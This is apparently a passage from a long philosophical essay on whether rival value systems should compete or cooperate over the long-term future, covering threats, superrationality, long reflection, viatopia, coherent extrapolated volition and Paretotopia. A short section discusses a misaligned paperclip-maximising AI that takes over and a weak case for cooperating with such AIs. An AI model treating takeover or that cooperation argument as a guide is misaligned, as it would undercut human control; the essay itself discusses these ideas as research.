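A second remedy is to refuse to give in to threats. If the ecologists know that the welfarists will never give in, they have no reason to make a threat, because carrying it out would only lose them 5 points. But the welfarists have to be believed, and it is hard to watch animals suffer when giving in would stop it. The ecologists may also commit themselves first, hoping that the welfarists will back down once they see that the threat is real. If both sides try to make themselves unable to back down, they may end up carrying out threats that both wanted to avoid.

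In 2018 Baumann proposed a third remedy, which he calls a surrogate goal. The target of a threat adopts a new aversion to something harmless, such as metal spheres of one exact size, and treats it as seriously as what it really fears. Anyone who wants to extort the welfarists can then threaten to make spheres instead of suffering animals, so if the talks fail, only spheres get made. This works only if the welfarists would give up as much to prevent the spheres as to prevent the suffering, and if the ecologists believe that they would. It might be easier to build such an aversion into an AI that bargains on someone's behalf than for that person to acquire it. Even then, a surrogate goal only reduces the harm done when a threat is carried out, and the welfarists could still lose most of what they own to people who threaten them with spheres.

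There is little public research on any of these remedies. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who say they haven't looked into the problem deeply, explain that people who study it are reluctant to publish because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

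## Should an actor hold back when no bargain is possible?

Bargains and threats require the parties to communicate, and lasting deals usually also require them to check on each other. Suppose the preservationist and the welfarist can neither communicate nor check on each other. Each must spend her budget on raising either the total or her own share, and neither will learn what the other chose until it is too late to respond.

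In the three-outcome example, a party that raises the total instead of its own share gives up 2 points and gives its rival 14 more, whatever the rival does. A party that cares only about its own points, and treats the rival's choice as fixed, should raise its share. But it should hold back if it has a reason to value a point for the rival at more than a seventh of a point of its own. *Considerations for growing the pie*, which draws on Christiano and MacAskill, collects five reasons for holding back. We can test most of them against this threshold.

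### Similar people, similar choices

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) describes an experiment he ran on twenty friends in 1983. Each had to decide, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect, and that one choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. If a defector was paired with a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Everyone would have received $57 if all twenty had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each.

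One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over it. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because nothing he did would affect what anybody else did.

Hofstadter thinks Nagel overlooked that all twenty players faced the same problem. If reason alone can solve it, reason must give everyone the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. The only possible results are then $57 for everyone or $19 for everyone, so a rational person cooperates. Hofstadter calls people superrational if they reason like this and count on each other to do so. He would cooperate even if the other players' sealed answers were already on the table. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will now think the other children probably wrote 39 too, even though her correction doesn't change what they wrote.

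Nagel's reasoning follows causal decision theory, under which people should choose the action with the best effects. Hofstadter's is closer to evidential decision theory, under which they should choose the action they would be happiest to learn they were going to take. A causal decision theorist can grant that the answers will probably match and still defect. She reasons that defecting pays more whatever is in the other envelopes, and that cooperating would be evidence that the others cooperated but would not cause them to. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his own clone. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

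Someone who accepts the evidential theory can have reason to hold back even if her rival isn't a clone. Let p be the probability that the rival raises the total if she does, and q the probability that the rival raises the total if she raises her own share. In the three-outcome example, raising the total is worth 34 + 14p to her and raising her share is worth 36 + 14q, so she should hold back if p − q is greater than one seventh. The more the parties dislike each other's futures, the larger this gap has to be and the weaker the argument for holding back. If each values the other's best future at 0 instead of 20, the gap has to exceed a third. At −50 it has to exceed five sevenths, and at −100 even certainty that the rival will choose as she does gives her no reason to hold back.

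The gap shrinks as the welfarist learns more about how people like her behave, because her own choice then adds less evidence. Suppose she starts out considering every fraction of people who would hold back equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one. If she holds back, the probability that the next person does the same is two thirds, and if she doesn't, it is one third. The gap of a third is more than enough. But if she first learns that six out of twenty similar people held back, as in Hofstadter's experiment, the two probabilities become 8/23 and 7/23, and the gap of 1/23 is far too small. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* quotes the slogan "ignorance is evidential power" for this effect in an essay on cooperation between similar reasoners.

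Similarity can also spread mistrust. In a game invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays more on average than pushing only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89 percent likely to hold back, even though it looks obviously right. Somebody who feels a slight doubt may realise that the others probably feel it too, which gives her a much better reason to doubt. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and notes that clever people may push the button sooner than slow ones.

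Real rivals also rarely face the same choice. Fourny (2017) proves that superrational play meets two standards of rationality proposed for players whose choices depend on each other, but the proof covers symmetric games. In the earlier variant where A got 80 percent of any probability taken from the empty future, A would raise the total out of self-interest, whatever B was like. B's restraint would therefore be no evidence of A's, so B might as well take what it can.

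### Choosing without knowing which side one is on

*Considerations for growing the pie* quotes a passage in which Christiano imagines that you could gain by imposing a large loss on a perfect copy of yourself, created a few seconds ago, who has the same opportunity. Most people hesitate. Christiano asks how long the copy would have to live its own life before you would go ahead, and what you should do if it has no such opportunity, or if you can see its choice before you make yours. He is not comfortable drawing a line anywhere between these cases, and says he would often cooperate without a realistic hope of getting anything back.

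He also appeals to a veil of ignorance, which means choosing rules as if you didn't know whom they would favour. If you didn't know whether you would be A or B, you would want both to raise the total, because you would then get 48 instead of 36 either way. If only A could enlarge its share, you would have to compare A's gain of 2 with B's loss of 14. These are on different scales, and the veil doesn't provide an exchange rate between them.

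The obvious reply is that nobody is actually behind the veil, since A knows that it is A. Some decision theorists answer that people do better overall if they stick to the policy they would have chosen before they learned their position. The essay on cooperation between similar reasoners illustrates this with two brothers sharing a pizza. If neither knew in advance who would be hungrier, both would agree that the hungrier one should get more. The less hungry brother should then keep to that agreement, even though they never actually made it.

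The essay questions whether this works for conflicts between value systems, because people already have some idea whether such a policy would favour them. Someone who commits to it because she suspects she will be on the winning side can't infer that those who suspect the opposite will commit too. The veil argument is more convincing as an argument about fairness. It then gives A a reason to hold back even if B won't, but only if A cares about being fair.

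### Rivals who will never meet

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends superrationality so that it doesn't require the local rival to resemble the actor. He argues that we probably live in a very large universe or a multiverse, which may therefore contain many civilisations that we will never contact. Some of their inhabitants may make decisions as we do but want different things.

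Suppose the preservationist is deciding whether to hold back for the sake of welfarists on Earth. On some distant planet, a welfarist who thinks as she does is deciding whether to hold back for the sake of preservationists there. If evidential reasoning is sound, the preservationist's restraint makes it more likely that the distant welfarist also holds back and leaves some alien forest wild. The preservationist then gains by her own values, even if the welfarists on Earth never return the favour. Oesterheld concludes that people who accept the argument should support ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and try to ensure that their wiser descendants act on it too.

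The argument requires the preservationist to care about wilderness on planets she will never see. It also requires that people's values don't depend too closely on how they make decisions. If nearly everyone who reasons like her also loves wilderness, her distant counterparts are preservationists too, and none of them can offer the concessions a welfarist could. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* lists this as an open question.

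The size of the universe does not make the case for holding back overwhelming. One actor's concession might be accompanied by a vast number of concessions elsewhere, but each value system receives a smaller share of attention as more take part. The gains come from shared priorities and from people helping the causes they are best placed to help.

People may also deceive themselves about which rule they are following. Someone whose favourite cause is popular might adopt the rule "do whatever benefits the most value systems" and think she is being impartial. A supporter of an obscure cause would have chosen a different rule, so her choice is no evidence of what that supporter will choose. The essay calls this mistake "superrationalizing".

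The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published some of this research, now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. CLR's *Overview* lists work from as recently as 2025 but says the subject is not currently a priority for the group.

### Doubt about one's own side

A causal decision theorist who has no interest in aliens may still worry that she is wrong about what the best future is. Let c be the probability she gives to B's values being right and A's being wrong. If she raises A's share, she gains 8 points if A is right and loses 8 if B is right, for an expected gain of 8 − 16c. If she raises the total, she gains 6 in either case. She should raise A's share only if c is below one in eight, which means she is more than 87.5 percent sure that A is right. Few people who have thought carefully about a hard moral question should be that sure. The calculation again assumes that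 a point means the same on both scales.

*Considerations for growing the pie* advises people to think of the friends they might give power to as well-meaning peers who may go on disagreeing about important things, not as "the champions of truth and goodness". In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill similarly argues that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim straight for it, and that locking in our best guesses could preserve errors we can't yet see.

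A side with the right values may also misuse its power. Suppose A's victory has a chance m of producing something worthless, while B would still reliably build its own best future. Raising A's share is then worth 8 − 10m to A, and raising the total is worth 6 − 5m, so holding back is better if m is above 40 percent. But if B is just as likely to misuse power, both values shrink by the same proportion, and raising one's own share is still better. The risk that power corrupts is therefore a reason for restraint only if it corrupts one's own side more than the other, or if restraint prevents anyone from gaining power.

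Uncertainty can even be a reason to fight. If the preservationist wants time to find out whether she is right, and the welfarist wants to settle the matter permanently, a welfarist victory would end the inquiry. This gives the preservationist good reason to defend her position, but not to impose her own answer.

### Other people's wishes, resistance and convergence

Some people think that what others would want after reflection matters in itself. If A counts each of B's points as worth a fraction w of one of her own, holding back is better once w exceeds one seventh. A decent person might well give a rival that much weight. But if the 20 points A assigns to B's best future already include her respect for B's wishes, she would be counting those wishes twice. The harder problem is that reflection may not improve everybody. If a slaveholder thought for a thousand years and still wanted slaves,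 it is not clear why his wishes should count at all. This reason for holding back is more convincing when each side finds the other's ideal strange or dull than when the ideal has victims.

Christiano also makes the practical point that projects with wide support get more help and meet less resistance. In the three-outcome example, raising one's share is worth 8 points and raising the total is worth 6, so the advantage disappears if opposition undoes a quarter of the effort spent on raising one's share. But people can only oppose what they notice, so this gives little reason for restraint to anyone who can act in secret. Easy approval also doesn't show that a project is worthwhile, since the abolitionists would have met far less resistance if they had built a harbour instead.

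The remaining reason depends on the disputed question of whether reflection would lead people to similar values. If it would, most people's considered values would be close to one's own. Raising one's share would then achieve almost nothing, while survival and good conditions for reflection would matter enormously. *Considerations for growing the pie* adds that, on some views, more is at stake in such a world, because people have more reason to care about the long run if others would share their moral convictions.

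Suppose that under convergence A comes to value B's future at 100. Raising the total is then worth 10 and raising A's share is worth nothing. Without convergence, the figures are 6 and 8 as before. If the stakes are the same in both cases, A should raise the total if the chance of convergence is more than one in six. If convergence would make everything matter five times as much, a 4 percent chance is enough. Someone who thinks that values matter just as much when nobody else shares them can reject the factor of five, but she would still need to be fairly sure that people won't converge before choosing to raise her share. This argument doesn't apply to an actor who is already sure that people won't converge, or who thinks that everyone else would converge on the wrong answer.

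### The case against restraint

Suppose A always raises the total and B always raises its share, and they face the same choice four times.

| | A's best future | B's best future | Empty future |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| After one round | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| After two | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| After three | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| After four | 10% | 90% | 0% |

A has reduced the risk of an empty future but left control of that future to B. This outcome is worth 28 to A, compared with 36 if both had competed for shares and the risk had stayed the same.

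The biologist Garrett Hardin made a similar argument about population. If society appeals to people's consciences to have fewer children, those who listen leave fewer descendants than those who don't. "Conscience is self-eliminating", he wrote, and he favoured penalties instead of appeals. Hofstadter suggests that the opposite may hold for whole civilisations, because those that can't cooperate destroy themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't help a restrained party within a civilisation, because the party's rivals may run its planet for millions of years before selection between civilisations has any effect.

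Restraint by most people may also achieve nothing if a few refuse. In another of Hofstadter's experiments, *Scientific American* offered readers a lottery prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could claim as many entries as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. Of more than 2,000 people who replied, 1,133 asked for a single entry. Nine wrote a googol, which is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and others wrote far larger numbers, so the prize was effectively zero. (Many of the 1,133 congratulated themselves on cooperating. Hofstadter disagreed, since the ideal was for each reader to roll an imaginary die with thousands of faces and enter only if one particular face came up.)

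The reader who commented on the 2026 post objected that talk of raising the total can also be a way to seize it. The reader's example is someone who persuades idealistic engineers to build an "open" AI for the benefit of all humanity, then closes the project and runs it for profit. The reader adds that one can often see this coming by asking who could say "I don't need you anymore" once the work is done. The objection shows that sincere and insincere appeals for restraint sound the same, but not that raising the total is a mistake.

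The post considers an actor who seeks power on behalf of everyone's values combined. It tentatively concludes that this would answer the decision-theoretic objection to seeking power and most of the objection based on other people's considered wishes. It would answer only some of the worry about being wrong, little of the practical objection, and none of the point about convergence. A further difficulty is that anyone planning to take everything for themselves would describe their plans the same way.

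### Reciprocity and self-defence

Reciprocity is a middle course between unconditional restraint and open competition. Its best-known version is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other side did last. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes the tournaments, run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, that made tit-for-tat famous. A party gives up 2 points by holding back today, but if it competes and its rival retaliates next time, it loses 14. Against a rival that plays tit-for-tat, a party should therefore hold back whenever the chance of a next time is above one in seven.

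But tit-for-tat works only if the players will meet again and each can see what the other did. Axelrod, whose work showed how well cooperation does in repeated games, was one of the friends Hofstadter wrote to in 1983. He defected without hesitation because they would play only once. A contest that ends in lock-in has a last round, and if everyone knows which round that is, nobody can use the threat of retaliation in it. Reciprocity is more useful during the long period before that, when the same groups meet repeatedly and can watch each other.

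A party can also defend what it has without trying to take more. The 2026 post allows for this, saying that people have "a moral obligation not to be eaten", which a footnote refines to an obligation not to be so edible that it encourages eating people. In the three-outcome example, the defence need not be complete. If A can block slightly more than a quarter of whatever B tries to take, raising B's share is worth less than 6 points to B, so even a selfish B does better by raising the total. Suppose each side spends a quarter of its budget on defence, which is just enough to deter the other, and the rest on raising the total. Each then gets 45 points, which is 3 fewer than if they had trusted each other completely and 9 more than if they had fought.

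The defence must be hard to use for attack, and the other side must expect it. Free software licences meet both conditions, and so do the rules of a cooperative, which stop a founder from dismissing the early workers and keeping what they built. An army or a more powerful AI system does not, because a rival can't tell whether its owner built it for protection. Each side's defence may then look to the other like preparation for an attack.

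### Do effective altruists free-ride?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. Its members usually look for causes that are important but neglected, and some worry that this amounts to defecting against donors with other values.

Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. A utilitarian thinks that AI safety research is 50 percent more valuable per dollar than work on climate change. An environmentalist thinks the same about nature conservation, and neither sees any value in the other's favourite. If each funds her favourite, each gets the equivalent of $1,500 of climate work. If both fund climate work, each gets $2,000. If only one does, she gets $1,000 and the other gets $2,500. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but restraint requires a larger sacrifice than before. A donor who funds climate work loses $500 of value and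 gives the other $1,000, so doing so makes sense only if she values the other's benefit at least half as much as her own.

The movement's critics say that it behaves like the donor who gets $2,500. Governments and other donors already spend heavily on climate change, so effective altruists call it less neglected and spend their own money on causes that few other people support. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, for example, tells readers to estimate how much good additional resources would do in each area, which normally means good by the reader's own values. (It also tells readers who coordinate with others to consider how those others will respond.)

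One defence is that the differences between causes are much larger than 50 percent. If a donor thinks her favourite is ten times as good as the shared cause, she gets $10,000 of value alone and only $2,000 from cooperation. In this model, cooperation is better only if the number of donors is greater than the factor by which each prefers her own cause, so four groups of donors who each see a tenfold difference have nothing to gain from it.

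The model assumes that a cause's last dollar does as much good as its first. If returns diminish instead, a donor who gives to both causes will divide her money so that the last dollar does equal good in each, by her own values. She then loses almost nothing by moving one more dollar to the shared cause, and the other donor benefits. Some mutual gain is therefore possible, though it may be too small to justify the effort of arranging it. A donor who gives nothing to the shared cause, because others have already funded it so well, would make a real sacrifice by moving a dollar to it.

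Another defence is that other people also value the movement's favourite causes. If 330 million Americans value safety at $5 million per expected life saved, cutting the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $1.65 trillion to them. Governments spend far less than that on the problem. On this view, effective altruists are doing work that nearly everyone would like done, though hardly anyone has asked them to do it. The defence is weaker for causes such as the suffering of wild insects, where supporters have to argue instead that they are acting for beings who can't donate.

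A sceptic might also point out that the climate movement will not respond to an effective altruist's donation by helping with AI safety. The criticism is stronger when it is based on imitation. If the method becomes popular, other donors may also leave shared causes for their own favourites, and everyone could end up worse off. Hofstadter compares such cases to a gas shortage in which the authorities ask every household to turn down the heating. One household can ignore the request without being noticed, but only if few others do the same.

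This criticism doesn't require evidential decision theory. When an organisation gives the same advice to thousands of readers, it causes many of them to act alike, so it should consider what happens if they all follow it. A single donor can more reasonably take everyone else's behaviour as given.

The wider argument concerns politics, since governments are the main way people with different values fund things together. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, argues against the prevailing versions of the criticism that effective altruism puts individual action first and ignores the moral importance of political institutions. Even if he is right, the two donors would each get $500 more if a tax took their money and spent it on the climate. Whether actual effective altruists resemble these donors depends on how much better their favourite causes are, which they and other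 donors disagree about.

### Certain actors and alien rivals

Suppose the welfarist is certain that her values are right. She no longer has to hold back in case the preservationist knows better, but she may still doubt that her successors will use the power she leaves them as she wants. The decision-theoretic arguments are unaffected, since they don't depend on any doubt about her values. Other people's considered wishes matter to her only if her own values give them weight, and the values of someone who cares only about suffering give them none. Resistance would hinder her as much as before, and her certainty may even provoke more of it. She has reason to wait for others to converge on her values if she thinks that anyone who reflects will see they are right, but not if she thinks that most people never will.

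Now suppose she is unsure of her values but her rival is nothing like her, such as an AI that wants only paperclips. Her choices are no evidence of what the AI will choose, so superrationality between the two fails. Oesterheld's argument could still apply, because it relies on distant reasoners who resemble her, but only if some of those reasoners want paperclips. Her moral uncertainty is no reason to give way unless she thinks paperclips might be what matters. She also has little reason to expect the AI to converge with her on values. *Considerations for growing the pie* judges other humans, and even aliens, more likely to do so than an AI that takes over.

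According to the post, there is still a case, perhaps a weak one, for some cooperation with misaligned AIs. Cooperating would mean giving less weight to stopping an AI takeover and more to dangers that threaten the AIs as well as us. One such danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. A welfarist who rejects evidential reasoning would have no reason to make even this shift in priorities for an AI that could neither reward her for it nor punish her for refusing.

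## Are there aims that do not favour one side's future?

Someone who decides not to fight for her own best future needs another aim. She could try to prevent extinction, but the holders of a few value systems would prefer extinction to the future they expect, and survival does not determine what kind of future follows. Other proposals aim at a state of society, or a way of making decisions, that people with different ideals could all accept for now.

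### Waiting before the irreversible choices

Ord and MacAskill have both promoted a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would look like. It would put off irreversible choices, such as settling other galaxies or removing the last wild predators, until after that debate. The preservationist and the welfarist can both accept this if each thinks she has the better arguments.

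Waiting is worse for some people than for others. A century of debate uses up only 0.01 percent of the time that matters to someone who cares about the next million years, but it may use up all the time left to someone who is old or ill. Waiting is also worse for the welfarist than for the preservationist, because wolves go on killing deer during the debate.

MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) describes a broader aim, which he calls viatopia. His Forethought essay *Viatopia* (7 January 2026) defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one version of this. MacAskill compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they choose a route.

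The philosopher John Rawls called things that a rational person wants whatever her other goals, such as health and freedom of thought, "primary goods". MacAskill looks for the equivalent for a whole society. He suggests wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. He also suggests institutions that keep many futures possible, help better arguments win, and are hard to overturn.

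Karl Popper recommended a more modest approach, piecemeal engineering, in which people fix the most urgent problems one at a time without aiming for a grand final goal. MacAskill doubts that this will be enough if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, since people would still have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* defends a view closer to Popper's. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect humanity to miss the best future, the reader would rather improve society so that it reliably moves toward better futures than aim for one narrow target.

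Even the primary goods are not quite neutral. A preservationist may not want society to become rich and clever enough to redesign every ecosystem, because she gets most of what she wants by default as long as nobody has the technology to do it.

A footnote to the newsletter edition of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, classes a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Whether a society passes can depend on whose values we use. Suppose survival is certain and the two parties from the three-outcome example have an even chance of prevailing. The society is then worth 60 to each, so it passes by both standards. If each valued the other's future below zero, no division of the odds could bring both up to the threshold of 50, and they would have to compromise or change their minds.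 With three equally strong parties, each has to value the others' futures at 25 or more for the society to pass by all three standards.

### Asking what everyone would want

Yudkowsky (2004) had earlier proposed a way for an extremely powerful AI to do the reflecting, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew more. An AI could extend this to moral opinions by modelling what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where their wishes agree.

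Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives two examples. Nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent it. People would probably go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that could rewrite or replace itself if people would want it to.

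One of his aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial settings. He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists building such an AI who are wise enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. The American would ignore "Obey the Qur'an". The only advice he might take is advice he would also give them, such as to include the whole world and to work out what people would want if they knew more.

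Arbital's account compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept a machine programmed with the other's figure, but both could accept one that calculates the mass from the evidence. The account adds that agreement is easier before the machine has produced an answer.

That qualification matters a great deal. Suppose the same two parties would otherwise fight with even odds, which is again worth 60 to each if the fight causes no losses. If each is 70 percent sure that reflection would favour its own values, each expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 from the procedure. They can't both be right. If the AI announces that the welfarist has won, the preservationist faces a future worth 20 to her and would rather fight, unless she accepts that she would have reached the same verdict herself. The terrorists in Yudkowsky's example reason similarly. Only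 a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they ask him to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam, which they expect to happen. The parties therefore need commitments that will still hold once they know the answer, and Arbital's account recommends setting these up in advance.

In *CEV*, Tomasik doubted that any of this would happen. He expected an army or company that built such an AI to give it the values of whoever held power there. He also thought that people with an unusual cause would achieve more by promoting the cause itself. A commenter replied that if some people's values were shut out, the first group to launch an AI would gain a great deal, and groups might race instead of deliberating carefully. Tomasik later became more sympathetic to the spirit of the proposal, because cooperating means giving up some of what you want in order to avoid getting nothing.

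### When there is plenty for everyone

Another way to weaken the motive to fight is to make the prize so large that nobody needs all of it. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler calls the result "Paretotopia", a range of outcomes in which every party gains enormously. He expects AI to make a huge expansion of production possible, and asks what happens if people anticipate it.

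Suppose two parties each own half of a stock of resources. Drexler assumes, for illustration, that value rises with the logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase adds the same value. In the table, a tenfold increase over a party's starting position scores 1.

| Share of the new total | Resources grow by half | Resources grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.52 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 3.00 |
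| 90% | 0.43 | 3.26 |
| 100% | 0.48 | 3.30 |

If resources grow by half and one party takes 90 percent of the total, the other ends up worse off than it began. If they grow a thousandfold, the party left with 10 percent is still 200 times richer than before. Larger growth also weakens the incentive to try to take everything. If a party that tries and fails is left with what it had at the start, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 37 percent when resources grow by half, but only above 91 percent when they grow a thousandfold.

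All this assumes that each party's values are logarithmic in resources. A party with linear values would still gamble at about even odds. In *Paretotopian goal alignment*, Drexler (2024) accepts that dividing the resources can still be a zero-sum game, and claims only that abundance can reduce the incentive for conflict.

Abundance doesn't help people who want to be richer than everyone else, either. Drexler suggests that billionaires could stay on top and build starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft, but two people who both want to be the richest would still be rivals. He also points out that people fear others' wealth because it tends to be used against them. His proposal therefore needs defences that nobody can turn into weapons.

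Some people also care about what others do with their share. If the preservationist had a thousand times as much wilderness, that would mean a thousand times as many starving deer to the welfarist.

### Wisdom ahead of technology

Tomasik's own candidate for a shared aim is to help wisdom grow faster than dangerous technology. He sets it out in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He takes the term "differential intellectual progress" from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted research on AI safety to outpace research on AI capabilities. Tomasik's version also covers philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation.

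Tomasik argues that most value systems would gain if AI were developed more slowly. A team in an arms race has to build whatever can win, even if it is far from what the team wants, and has no time to consider anyone else. With more time, developers could look for designs that suit several parties. Tomasik imagines medieval people who developed technology so fast that they were about to build a general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubts they could have made up for the centuries of learning they had missed.

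The slowdown has to be general, because if only thoughtful people slowed down, careless ones would be more likely to win. Tomasik is also unsure whether faster economic growth helps, since it can make countries more tolerant and more dependent on each other's trade but can also fund weapons. If AI arrives when the world economy is four times its present size, that will take about 35 years at 4 percent annual growth and 70 years at 2 percent. The faster growth would leave people wiser when AI arrives only if they learned more than twice as much each year as they would with slower growth.

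People also disagree about what wisdom is. Tomasik considers forecasting tournaments and similar ways to improve government decisions, but worries that armies might use them. He suspects that people who mainly want to reduce suffering would gain more from philosophical work, which seems more likely to encourage compassion and tolerance. Someone who thinks her country is already too tolerant may see this work as another campaign for Tomasik's values.

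### Who gets a vote?

Any shared procedure needs rules about who takes part, and these rules change who is likely to win. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to give citizenship to chimpanzees. Tomasik calls this choice arbitrary and asks why it should leave out animals, the dead, or people who might have been born but weren't. He says that any choice of whom to include already builds in the chooser's own values.

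One defence is that only humans can obstruct the project, so including all of them is the obvious way to keep the peace. That explains why deer have no bargaining power, but it doesn't show that what happens to them matters less.

Animals could still do well if the rules gave weight to how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. According to Arbital's account, animal activists would not have to seize control of the procedure, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals after superintelligence. That seems plausible for factory farms, but it is less reassuring about wild animals because preservationists also feel strongly.

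Yudkowsky also suggests that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. On Earth, this favours the preservationist, because the wolves are already here and the welfarist is the one who wants a change. On a lifeless planet it favours the welfarist, who only has to stop people from introducing wolves. (Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the AI's initial settings, because a requirement to compromise is hard to remove once it is in place.)

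Future people raise a different difficulty, because the decision shapes who they will be. If a civilisation raises its children to love wilderness, they will be glad of it, but if it abolishes predation, later generations will be horrified that anyone ever allowed it. Nobody can find out what future people want before choosing a future. In practice, people alive today have to speak for them, and will probably imagine descendants who share their own views.

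MacAskill warned that digital minds could soon outnumber human voters. A single mind that copied itself would need only 33 doublings to outvote present-day humanity. A commenter on Tomasik's critique says the existing population could agree to rule this out before a race to make copies began. But counting voters as of a fixed date gives a lasting advantage to whichever groups are numerous on that date. Tomasik notes that there are many Catholics today partly because their religion discouraged birth control. If the rules exclude digital minds, those minds depend, like the deer, on the sympathy of voters.

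Even a rule that treats everyone identically can have terrible results. Suppose the parties negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a lottery picks one person as dictator. Suppose also that 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off giving the 1 percent every resource in the universe in return for being spared. Thomas Cederborg pointed this out, and in a 2023 note to Arbital's account Yudkowsky agreed that it was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery.

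### What counts as reflection?

Tomasik thinks there are astronomically many ways to work out what people would want, and that small differences in method could change the result drastically. For example, Yudkowsky would have an AI model people as they learn from each other, rather than as they think alone. This seems sensible, but it probably gives more influence to people whose opinions spread easily in conversation.

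Some people reject reflection itself. Suppose a woman believes that God has told her how to live, and that faith is valuable because it doesn't depend on argument. Yudkowsky answers that if her scripture really is the source of all goodness, better-informed people will recognise this. He adds that if people turned out not to want a machine to predict their moral judgements, the procedure should fail harmlessly. His first point will not satisfy her, since she may see a cleverer, doubting version of herself as corrupted and have no wish to obey it.

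The procedure gives her some protection, because it is supposed to consider only the parts of her personality that she would want considered. But the views other people would reach on reflection could still outweigh hers. She would have less to accept under viatopia, since nobody would act on a simulated version of her opinions. She would still live in a society that tried to make people more willing to question their values, and she might reasonably fear that her grandchildren would lose their faith.

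None of these aims is completely neutral, but a biased procedure can be better than a fight. Suppose a party values its own future at 100 and its rival's at 20. If a rule lowers its chance of prevailing from 50 to 45 percent, the party loses 4 points. In the earlier model of a contest, each side spent 12 points on fighting. But the woman with the scripture may lose far more than 4 points, and if enough people are in her position, they may prefer to fight.

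### Can good values survive competition?

Even if the parties agree to reflect, someone else may use the time to expand. Carlsmith has asked whether actors with good values can compete at all with actors who seek only growth, and he separates two problems that people often treat as one.

Competition between value systems creates two problems. The first is a wasteful race, which better coordination could solve because every competitor would gain. The second is that some values may be better suited to winning. A utilitarian can copy every move of a rival who wants paperclips, and only has to behave differently once the fighting is over and it is time to use the resources. But an agent that values growth for its own sake never reaches that point. It would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody can persuade it to slow down for mutual benefit, because it doesn't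 want anything that slowing down would provide.

A small growth advantage becomes large if it lasts. Suppose a reflective civilisation and a growth-seeking one start out equal, and the second grows 1 percent faster each century. After 1,000 centuries it is about 21,000 times as large.

Reflective people may have other handicaps. They may refuse to lie or exploit suffering workers, they may have fragile human bodies to protect, and they stop to ask whether they are making a mistake. Growth-seekers can also arise without anyone creating them on purpose. If some groups gradually come to value power for its own sake, they will tend to outgrow their neighbours.

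The calculation assumes that there is always more space to grow into. If star systems are easy to defend, the growth-seekers can take only unclaimed systems, and the reflective civilisation keeps whatever it settled before they arrived. A civilisation that postpones settlement during a long reflection therefore risks losing systems to the growth-seekers. Carlsmith also doubts that a world of growth-seekers would be entirely bleak. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, and agents that intelligent might be conscious. He still thinks the best futures probably require limits on such competition, though he finds the control needed to impose them frightening.

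### Who guards the waiting period?

An agreement to wait might hold without a central authority as long as only a few groups could break it and the others could see them preparing. It becomes fragile once many groups can launch a ship that nobody can catch. Someone then needs the power to prevent launches, which gives the groups a reason to fight over who holds that power.

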